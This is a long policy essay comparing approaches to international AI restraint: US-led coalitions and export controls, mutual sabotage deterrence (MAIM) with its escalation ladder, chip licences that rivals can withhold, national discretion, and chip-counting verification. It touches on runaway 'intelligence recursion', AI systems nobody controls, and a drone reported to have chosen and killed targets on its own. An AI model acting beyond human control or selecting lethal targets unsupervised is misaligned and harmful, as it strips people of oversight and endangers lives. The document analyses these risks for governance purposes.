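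The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is much more openly about advantage. Its cover carries the tagline "Winning the Race" (Phenomenal World, 2025). The administration proposed selling allies complete packages of American hardware, models and software, enforcing the chip controls more strictly, and exploring chips that can reveal their location. It wanted allies to adopt matching controls and not to fill orders that American companies had to refuse. For allies that filled them anyway, it recommended using the foreign direct product rule and tariffs. It proposed no limit on how much computing power American companies could use.

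The State Department launched Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition, in December 2025. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the coalition's founding text a non-binding declaration of intent. The text, which Japan's foreign ministry published with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), commits signatories to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Signatories also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies on sensitive technologies, but they accept no limits on their own chips or models.

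If anything, the coalition has moved further from restraint. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). At the signing event, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports. In November, ten participants signed a further declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. The declaration covers technologies that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The signatories plan five working groups, on subjects from supply chains to security, but none on limiting their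 own AI.

Advantage and restraint may still be compatible, because a country with a large lead can slow down without losing it. If an American pause today would shorten the country's lead by about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, American developers have almost no room to stop alone. With a two-year lead, they could stop for eighteen months and still be ahead. Anthropic made a similar argument in May 2026, saying that tighter controls could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a destabilising close race with China.

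But a country with a lead doesn't have to use it this way. American companies would still be racing each other, and a government that describes AI as a race to win has little reason to order a pause. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, goes further in *The Hopium Wars*, where he argues against the entente and writes that if the United States and China race to build artificial general intelligence, "the only winners will be machines". His objection depends on the technology being very hard to control, in which case a coalition that denies chips to its rivals while training freely mostly changes who builds the dangerous system.

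A dominant power that wanted restraint would hold its own developers to the limit and would resume selling chips to a rival that accepted the limit too. American controls do neither. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and let them resume later that year, without asking China to limit its AI in return.

### Nobody to appeal to

A dominant power that enforces the limits judges its own conduct as well as everyone else's. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. That risk is especially awkward here because many of the most capable models come from the United States, the enforcing country. A foreign government that suspected an American company of a reckless training run could not request an inspection or withhold chips.

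Allies experienced a mild form of this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the national security concerns cited for the order as undefined. The order made no exception for partners, and it came the same month Washington was enlarging Pax Silica. Helberg, without commenting on Anthropic, defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing advanced models as a way to protect partners from attack, according to The National. He may have been right about the danger, but the partners had no agreed way to check the evidence or contest the decision.

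Amodei would address the problem partly with checks inside each country. He suggests, for instance, that courts or a legal panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and he wants companies and governments to restrain each other. These checks would mainly protect a country's own citizens. Each member of his coalition would also keep full authority over its own affairs, which makes it harder for one member to inspect another. The treaty designs don't entirely solve the problem either, since the MIRI draft lets each of the two great powers veto a finding against itself. But they do give the United States obligations that other states could accuse it of breaking.

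### Rivals who build their own

States often respond to a dominant power by arming or allying against it. A policy one state considers defensive can look to its rival like preparation for attack, leading the rival to arm in response. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring this "security dilemma". The charge seems fair as applied to the June 2026 essay, which discusses winning at length but says almost nothing about how Beijing would see it.

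An article in the Cairo Review reports that by May 2025, China had retaliated against American controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and Huawei was trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. The article also warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to a decisive AI system built on Taiwanese chips, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. This is speculation, but nobody can rule it out, and such action would threaten the factories that American leverage depends on.

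Supporters of the entente can reply that China would want advanced AI and its own chips in any case. This is probably true, but it leaves open how much the controls have sped up or slowed down that effort. Supporters can also reply that rivals will eventually prefer to join, but that depends on what joining requires. In Amodei's version, members must reject AI-powered repression as well as meet standards for safe models. The Chinese leadership would have to change how it governs, which is a much bigger demand than a cap on training runs.

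Washington would deter China better by offering to sell it chips if it accepted inspections. Refusing to sell chips whether or not China limits its AI gives China no reason to accept a limit. But the chips would also make China stronger, so a power that mainly wants to stay ahead will be reluctant to make the offer. Chinese readers may also doubt that the offer is sincere. A Fudan University commentary on Amodei's essay looks for the commercial interests behind Anthropic's policy positions, and Anthropic does compete with the Chinese developers that the export controls restrict.

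### Allies with something to sell

The table of chokepoints also shows where the coalition is vulnerable. Much of the supply chain that Washington controls is in other countries, whose companies lose sales when they refuse Chinese orders. If ASML resumed unrestricted sales of its best machines, controls on finished chips would matter much less within a few years. The Cairo Review reports that the October 2022 rules drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, and that both continued to resist parts of them.

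Supporters of this view would reward membership and punish allies that fill the gap, and the Action Plan and Pax Silica combine both approaches. The rewards seem to have worked reasonably well. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026) reported that in March 2026 EU governments refused to let the European Commission open talks on joining Pax Silica. Three months later, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had joined. The Netherlands had attended the first summit without signing, but by June The National was listing it as a member.

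Joining was easy, though, because the declaration is not binding. Downs and colleagues would call this shallow cooperation, and it is weak evidence that the same governments would give up valuable exports for years. Threatening allies with the foreign direct product rule may make them comply for now, but it gives them a reason to build supply chains without American parts. When the EU refused talks in March, it was already preparing a plan to reduce its strategic dependencies, particularly in microchips.

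Helberg told a congressional committee that the defining question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and "who will be forced to depend on those who do", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. He was arguing for a coalition of partners, but a partner without its own chip industry could easily see itself as one of the dependent countries. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had already objected to their place in the middle tier of the Diffusion Framework, which the Atlantic Council describes as keeping them at least a generation behind the frontier. All three have since joined Pax Silica and were among the ten signatories of its November declaration. The Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based, did not sign it.

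## The case for deterrence between rivals

A coalition led by Washington gives Beijing no procedure for stopping an American training run it fears. Advocates of deterrence point out that Beijing could still stop the run by damaging the data centre, and that Washington could do the same in China. They argue that both governments would show restraint without a common inspectorate or a single enforcer, because each expects the other to wreck any project that looks like a bid for dominance.

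The best-known case for deterrence is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They called this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the paper's prediction from its recommendation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that great powers will threaten each other's AI projects whatever anyone advises, and they recommend that governments make this standoff as stable as they can.

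### Why a rival might not wait

The prediction starts from what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such a state could field new weapons faster than any rival and might even escape nuclear deterrence. A promise of peaceful use wouldn't help, because rivals wouldn't trust it. Russia, for example, would not believe such a promise from the United States.

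They expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. In their critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that one country could pull far enough ahead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that no rival could close. It could also produce a system nobody controls, so even allies would have reason to fear it.

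Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because frontier developers depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to move underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The threat escalates in steps. A government would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, open cyber attacks and, if those failed, physical strikes on data centres. The most extreme step is attacking targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a warning that worse may follow and time to back down.

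To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to signal which activities would provoke a response and to keep discussing these red lines. They also want states to develop inspections and to avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that would alarm a rival. Delaney advises supporters of the scheme that governments should put data centres in remote places, so that an attack kills fewer people, and should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. The security advice is awkward because *Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and a company whose systems Chinese intelligence can enter may also be open to other intruders.

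### Seeing the moment

A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival had attacked anyone, so it would have to judge how close the rival was to a decisive lead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains some of the difficulties. AI speeds up research gradually, so a developer could approach full automation without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a foreign spy service would know even less than they do. A finished model can also become more capable with better tools and further training.

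The rarity of real violations makes this worse. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has begun a recursion. If it has, the intelligence service notices 90% of the time, and if it hasn't, the service raises a false alarm 10% of the time. Only about a third of the alarms would be real, so a government that struck at every alarm would hit an innocent rival about twice as often as a guilty one.

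Inspections would reduce the false alarms, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of attack to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't detect, and it can't detect one until its threat has won it access. It could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but that would be closer to blackmail.

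Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can still deter. Nobody knows how destructive a cyber attack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. The comparison seems weak, because a power failure is obvious and a recursion might look like ordinary research. Their answer on timing is better. MIRI fears that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. If they are right, a suspicious government would have time to gather more evidence before acting.

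MIRI would rather draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This would make violations easier for rivals to see, but it would also delay some benefits of AI. Deterrence would then closely resemble the Protective Actions in the MIRI treaty draft.

### What a delay is worth

Even a government that acted in time might only slow its rival down. MIRI notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier copy if someone corrupts it. Chips of different makes, held by different owners, are also hard to disable all at once. In tabletop exercises, where participants play out a crisis, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI admits that the sample is small. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds it implausible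 that deterrence would halt progress permanently, but counts the slowdown on both sides as an advantage over a race.

The threat of having its project destroyed may not deter a state that expects to lose nothing else. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, point out that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. It may as well continue and hope that the programme survives.

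Suppose a state must spend another 10 units to finish a project, and success would be worth 100. If sabotage is the only penalty, a calculating state will continue unless the sabotage has more than a 90% chance of stopping the project. If success would be worth 1,000, the chance has to exceed 99%. Sabotage that reliable seems unlikely. If the attacker also inflicts a loss of 100 whenever it stops the project, a chance above 45% is enough to deter a state that values success at 100. This is why MIRI expects governments to gradually move from sabotage to broader punishment, which carries a much higher risk of war.

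Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

Whether a delay is enough depends on what the rival fears. If the United States leads China by about six months, sabotage that delays American developers by six months would erase the lead. Neither country would then have superintelligence alone, though both might still get it. If the rival fears that nobody can control such a system, the delay helps only if researchers use the time to make it safer.

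### Threats between nuclear powers

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats an objection from the RAND commentary that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney's review counters that computing power is still centralised enough to make sabotage relatively easy. An attacker might therefore set a rival back badly by disabling a few large sites. But this would risk retaliation from a nuclear power, so the rival may doubt that the attacker would do it. The threat of cyber attacks is more credible because states already use them, but cyber attacks probably do less lasting damage.

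The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons or build a perfect defence against them. If so, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion, and would have less reason to risk war over a data centre. Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a government could attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never possible.

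Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the chain, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. This gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The result is very sensitive to his guesses, since 80% at each step would give 51% and 50% would give 12.5%. The steps also affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate.

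The RAND commentary warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war. They argue that the race creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that a ladder of lesser responses is safer than improvised strikes. This is a fair answer to critics who blame them for the danger, but Mazarr disputes that the danger is so great. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, none of which would give one country a sudden monopoly. He also reports that, when he wrote, neither government seemed to be preparing for such a moment. If he is right, a standing threat of sabotage could make a manageable period more dangerous.

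Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, stay roughly level, and make their societies more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and don't try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

This leads to opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want them to remain somewhat exposed, while Mazarr wants governments to harden, disperse and conceal them. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects could withstand cyber attacks and other sabotage but not missiles, deterrence would rest on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Dispersal and concealment would also make it harder for treaty inspectors to count chips.

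### Licences that a rival can withhold

A state could halt a rival's data centre without attacking it if the chips there needed that state's permission to run. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose this as a "less explosive" variant of MAIM. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a secure processor on an AI chip that can check or restrict what the chip does. In the simplest form of their mutual veto, the chips in each bloc need an operating licence that the other bloc keeps renewing. If one bloc refuses to renew, the other's chips stop when their licences expire. The other bloc can then refuse too, so either bloc can in effect halt the chips in both.

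The veto is meant to give a state that is falling behind enough leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology, and Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use it regularly. It would therefore protect the balance of power more than safety. Two blocs that were satisfied with each other's progress could keep renewing licences while both built something dangerous. The veto also wouldn't stop chips that lacked the device, so the blocs would still have to oversee production and look for secret stockpiles.

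Refusing to renew a licence is less drastic than a missile strike and easier to reverse, so the threat is easier to believe. A government that acts on a false alarm can undo much of the harm by renewing the licences. But a refusal may still come too late. By the figures in the MIRI treaty draft, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the last 30 days of a licence, about 260 times the draft's limit for a training run. One-day licences would reduce this to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but then a failed connection could shut down whole data centres overnight. A veto limited to new kinds of training runs would spare existing services, though Aarne and Petrie expect it to be harder to build.

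By joining an agreement on AI, the leading state would give its rival a power over it that the rival doesn't have now. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to argue that joining could still be worthwhile. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance, losing is worth nothing, and a state that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning. Breaking it is then worth 1.125 times the present balance. That advantage disappears if the race also carries an 11% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. Aarne and Petrie give a threshold of about 10%. But a government that valued victory at five times the present balance would break the agreement unless it put the risk of catastrophe above 73%.

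The veto could also become a weapon. During a confrontation over Taiwan, for example, Chinese intelligence might wrongly report that the United States is hiding unlicensed chips, and Beijing might withhold the next renewals as a precaution. As the licences expired, American companies, hospitals and perhaps military planners would lose the AI systems they rely on. Washington wouldn't be able to tell whether this was a precaution or the start of an attack, and it might decide to use its forces while their systems still worked.

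The timing of renewals could make refusal more tempting. If American licences expired on the 1st of the month and Chinese ones on the 15th, Beijing could refuse on the 1st and keep its own chips running for two weeks while American ones stood idle. A shared expiry date would remove that advantage, but the country that depended less on AI would still suffer less from a halt, and a country with hidden chips could keep using them. Governments would probably want to exempt military chips for this reason, which would leave some of the most worrying uses of AI outside the veto.

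Aarne and Petrie also warn that one bloc could exploit a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict the other's chips. They suggest fitting each device with two processors, one from each bloc, both of which must authorize the chip before it will run. They also worry that if chips enforced shared limits, a state that secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could become the only one not bound by those limits. If each side could veto the use of the other's chips, such a state could even switch off its rival's chips while its own kept running.

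Aarne and Petrie describe a safer licensing rule, under which a chip keeps running if any one of several major states signs its license. If five states each have an independent 5% chance of refusing in a given year, a rule that requires every signature has a 23% chance of stopping the chips that year. With a rule that requires only one, the chance is about one in three million. Requiring only one signature protects a country from blackmail by a single rival, but it also removes that rival's power to stop a project it fears.

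## The case for leaving restraint to each state

Advocates of national discretion want each state to set its own limits on AI through its legislature, courts and armed forces, within existing international law. They want governments to refuse outside control over their AI, whether it would come from an international inspectorate, a licensing office in Washington or a rival armed with missiles.

The United States argued for leaving restraint to each state at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, in a meeting on AI that France had convened. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new global structures (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He said that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans, and told the other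 governments, "You should do the same for your people" (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). The US position allows some cooperation. In June, a senior State Department official said that Washington was still talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

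China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based global system of governance as soon as possible. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026) lists technical standards, better regulation and emergency measures among his proposals. Fu also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to pursue "digital hegemony", dpa-AFX reports. On military AI, he asked states to avoid an arms race and keep the final decision in human hands, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026).

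None of the proposals in these reports would cap anyone's chips or admit inspectors to a data centre, and a system based on consensus would let China block any rule it disliked. The two governments disagreed sharply about global institutions, but there is no sign that either offered to let the other check its work. 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, for the Chinese agency Xinhua, that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted states to decide on controls at the national level. In November a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, and CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* notes that the resolution explicitly excludes military use.

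### A capability that nobody can count

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the most hostile case against treaties. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number, while AI is a general capability with many uses. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would find nothing different in the inventory. States compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think that none of these is suited to inspections or ceilings. (A footnote says that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this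 argument, from a conversation with one of the authors.)

Dodge and Hochberg also expect compliance to be one-sided. American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements as precedents. They also fear that cooperation would spread the technology. The American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s shared civilian nuclear expertise, some of which ended up in weapons programmes.

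Their alternative involves hardly any restraint. They argue that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and cloud access.

### Three constraints

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary of energy, reaches a milder conclusion in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. He separates the use of AI within a country from the development of more capable models. He thinks governments can regulate use, and many already do, but he objects to international limits on development.

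Koonin's first argument concerns verification. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and reactors, and even a biological weapons programme may need large trials or suspicious DNA orders. He argues that AI development leaves no comparable trace, because training a model on rented chips looks like forecasting the weather, and the work can be done in a bedroom.

The second is self-interest. States break promises once keeping them hurts their interests, as Koonin thinks they did with their promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions. He expects promises to limit AI to be even harder to keep, because a state that holds back may lose military power as well as income.

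A limit on AI might also delay better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields, so doctors, farmers and software developers would all have reasons to oppose it. Most countries could forgo nuclear weapons without much domestic protest, but Koonin doubts that any administration could resist these groups indefinitely.

### What a bedroom can train

Much of this is true of finished models and much less true of frontier compute. Koonin's own example is a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts in training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. With 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for a model of this size in 2024, the total is

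6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is six times the limit in the MIRI treaty draft. By the draft's figures, the 16 H100s that anyone could keep undeclared would need more than twelve years to complete the training. Finishing in three months would take about 800 H100s, worth about $25 million. A few chips at home would be enough to run the finished model, but not to train it.

Training the model in a bedroom becomes more realistic with time. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, after four years the same model would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and 16 H100s could train it in about two months. Koonin's objection is therefore strong against any plan to keep an existing capability scarce for long, but weaker against a limit on the largest new models, which still need large data centres. He is right that an outsider can't easily tell what the chips in a data centre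 are doing, but a cap on how many chips a state owns doesn't require knowing that.

Dodge and Hochberg face a similar difficulty. They say that computing time can't be inspected or capped, yet they want the US government to restrict cloud access and even chips "already in the wild". A seller can refuse a new order without knowing how many chips the buyer has, but restricting chips sold years ago requires knowing where they are, which is much the same information a treaty inspector would want.

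Supporters of leaving restraint to each state cite evasion as a weakness of a treaty register, but if smugglers and cloud customers can defeat a register, they can also weaken the export controls that these supporters favour. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. An earlier Reuters review of public tenders found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

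### When only one side cheats

Dodge and Hochberg's point about asymmetric cheating deserves more weight because it doesn't depend on the technology. Suppose mutual restraint would leave the United States 10 points better off than continuing to race, but holding back while China secretly continued would leave it 50 points worse off. Without a way to detect cheating, the United States should join the agreement only if China is at least 83% likely to comply. If the United States could detect cheating 90% of the time, early enough to resume training with a loss of only 5 points, the required likelihood would fall to about 49%.

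So the argument is decisive against an unverified agreement with a distrusted rival but much weaker against a verified one. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that China is almost certain to cheat, in which case even 49% is far too much to ask. But verification could lower the chance of cheating, because a government has less to gain from it if it expects to be caught within months and to lose its rival's restraint as a result.

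The more open country would also gain more from monitoring. China can already learn a good deal about American data centres from newspapers, court cases and company accounts. Americans learn less about Chinese ones this way, so they would learn more from reciprocal inspections. If both sides really stopped, the leader would stay ahead, so the claim that a slowdown favours the follower assumes that the follower keeps advancing.

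The precedents are mixed. By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, other governments knew about the German violations of Versailles and lacked the will to respond, so better inspections wouldn't have helped. If a state broke a compute agreement, the others could at least resume their own training without anyone's permission. Koonin points out that states have repeatedly broken the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. But the biological weapons convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. The chemical weapons convention does have inspectors, and Koonin himself recommends it as a model for narrow agreements, calling it "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing".

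His comparison with climate policy also seems a little strained. Almost every country emits greenhouse gases, and each receives only a small share of the benefit from its own cuts. A limit on the largest training runs would mainly need the consent of two governments, each with a large stake in whether the other complied. A better objection is that the lost benefits would make a limit politically hard to sustain. The MIRI draft would spare existing models and applied research, but it couldn't replace whatever larger general-purpose models would have discovered. Public support for a limit would probably weaken every year that nothing went wrong.

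### The law that already applies

Several powers argue that military AI needs no new rules because the law of armed conflict already covers every weapon. Russia, the United States and India have each defended a version of this view in UN and CCW talks, with Russia the most opposed to new limits. The law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, so it already forbids using a weapon that can't be aimed at a military target. Attackers must also take feasible precautions and cancel an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. Many states must review the legality of a new weapon before they field it. Supporters add that rules about results can outlast a particular technology, and that a ban might rule out weapons that would hit fewer civilians than human gunners do.

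This is a reasonable answer to the claim that autonomous weapons operate in a legal vacuum, but it does little to solve the problem of proof. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes an information technology professor as saying that in August 2026 a Russian drone apparently chose a target by itself and killed three Ukrainians. To judge whether such a strike was legal, an investigator would need to know what the drone's sensors registered, how the army had tested it and what its operators expected it to do. The attacking army holds nearly all of that evidence.

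The law also regulates how armies fight. It doesn't limit how many autonomous weapons a state builds, prevent an arms race or stop two automated forces from escalating a border incident. It doesn't cover the size of a company's training run either, so a government that thinks the law is sufficient for weapons still needs a separate argument about frontier compute.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department launched in February 2023, is the most developed attempt to build on existing law without a treaty. Governments that endorse it accept ten measures. Among other things, they should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, train users, test each system for a defined purpose throughout its life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early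 version asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that governments began endorsing in November 2023 left this out.

The declaration has no verification mechanism. Under it, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit its systems, but foreign governments have no right to see the results. It creates no inspectorate or complaints procedure. This is because Washington wanted many governments to agree quickly on good practice, and the text creates no legal obligations to check.

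By late 2024 nearly sixty states had endorsed the declaration, including most of NATO but neither China nor Russia. It remains voluntary, and it is unclear how actively the Trump administration promotes it. Downs and colleagues would probably call it shallow, because a competent army wants tested weapons and trained operators anyway. An inexperienced army may still benefit from the list, and officials can cite it against colleagues who want to skip a test.

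Koonin would go further than the military powers. He thinks states might agree to prohibit lethal weapons without meaningful human control, AI help in designing biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on nuclear command systems. He chooses these partly because states would give up few benefits by banning them, which makes sense. But he also expects the bans to be easier to verify, and for autonomous weapons the opposite seems true. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre far more easily than establish whether a drone's software waits for human approval.

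### What one state can achieve alone

A state can reduce the dangers that come from its own companies and army without waiting for other states. Suppose two countries each have an independent 10% chance of causing an AI catastrophe, for a combined risk of 19%. If one halves its own risk, the total falls to 14.5%. If both do, it falls to just under 10%. But if the second country takes advantage of the first one's caution by hurrying, and this raises its own risk to 15%, the total returns to about 19%.

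Unilateral restraint therefore works best where it puts a state at little disadvantage against its rivals. An army that tests its drones properly loses fewer of its own soldiers to malfunctions, whatever its enemy does. Koonin would require frontier companies in the United States to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body, which would slow them only slightly. He acknowledges that this would not protect the public from developers in other countries, and he wants more spending on defences against attacks that use AI.

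By contrast, a national cap on training runs mostly burdens the country that adopts it, and a rival can cancel much of the benefit. Koonin calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication" and wants the United States to stay at the frontier. The US government has gone little further than voluntary measures. By his account, a presidential order of June 2026 invites frontier companies to share models with federal evaluators but expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

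## Can undeclared computing power be found?

Koonin doubted that inspectors could detect AI development at all, and almost every scheme for limiting frontier compute depends on whether he is right. Treaty inspectors can't visit a data centre they don't know about, nor can a rival threaten it. To find undeclared chips, a verifier first works out how many AI chips the factories have made, subtracts those it has confirmed, and looks for the rest.

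### Counting from the factory

Chips are easiest to count at the production stage because so few factories can make advanced ones. A verifier with access to the factories' records could list each chip by serial number and follow it through sales and shipping documents to a data centre. The owner would declare which chips the site holds, and inspectors would visit to check the serial numbers. If the factories made a million chips, and inspectors have counted 930,000 and watched the destruction of 40,000, then 30,000 are unaccounted for. These may be in a secret data centre, or the records may contain a mistake.

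No verifier has this access yet, but the research organisation Epoch AI has roughly estimated who owns AI chips without it. It infers Nvidia's chip sales from the company's revenue and mix of products. Its *AI Chip Owners* then assigns chips to owners using company reports, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses these estimates to work out how many chips remain unexplained. Epoch traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips worldwide, apparently counted in H100-equivalents, to particular companies. It attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole, excluding smuggled chips, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would explain much of this remainder and leave roughly a million chips, which gives a very rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden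 cluster.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the sites that Epoch AI had located held only 15% of the total. By late November 2026, its map had grown to 96 data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Epoch looks mainly for very large sites, which partly explains the 15% figure. A government with sales records and the power to demand answers should be able to locate a much larger share.

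Even a good count of the world's computing power could miss a secret project, since an error of 1% in the total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Delivery times add to the uncertainty. Epoch records a sale when the hardware reaches its first buyer, often a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are in use. If factories shipped 12 million H100-equivalents a year and each took two months to reach a data centre, 2 million would be in transit at any moment. A verifier with only the totals couldn't tell a diverted shipment from a late one, so it would have to track individual chips.

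Tracking new chips is much easier than finding old ones. The world's stock is growing so fast that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A tracking system that began today could therefore soon cover most of the world's computing power. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Companies have already sold around 20 million H100-equivalents without such tracking, and the number rises with each year of delay.

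### Whose consent each method needs

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden data centres or training runs. A state can use the first five in the table without the suspected state's permission. The three kinds of inspection require it, and the last two require an agreement with the countries that make the chips.

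| Method | What it can reveal | Consent needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | None | Small or hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and training runs | None in principle | States can isolate or frighten staff |
| Energy monitoring | Large, steady electricity use | None for espionage; the suspected state's for meters | Some factories look similar |
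| Customs data | Unusual imports of chips and equipment | None, though exporters' records help | Misses chips made at home |
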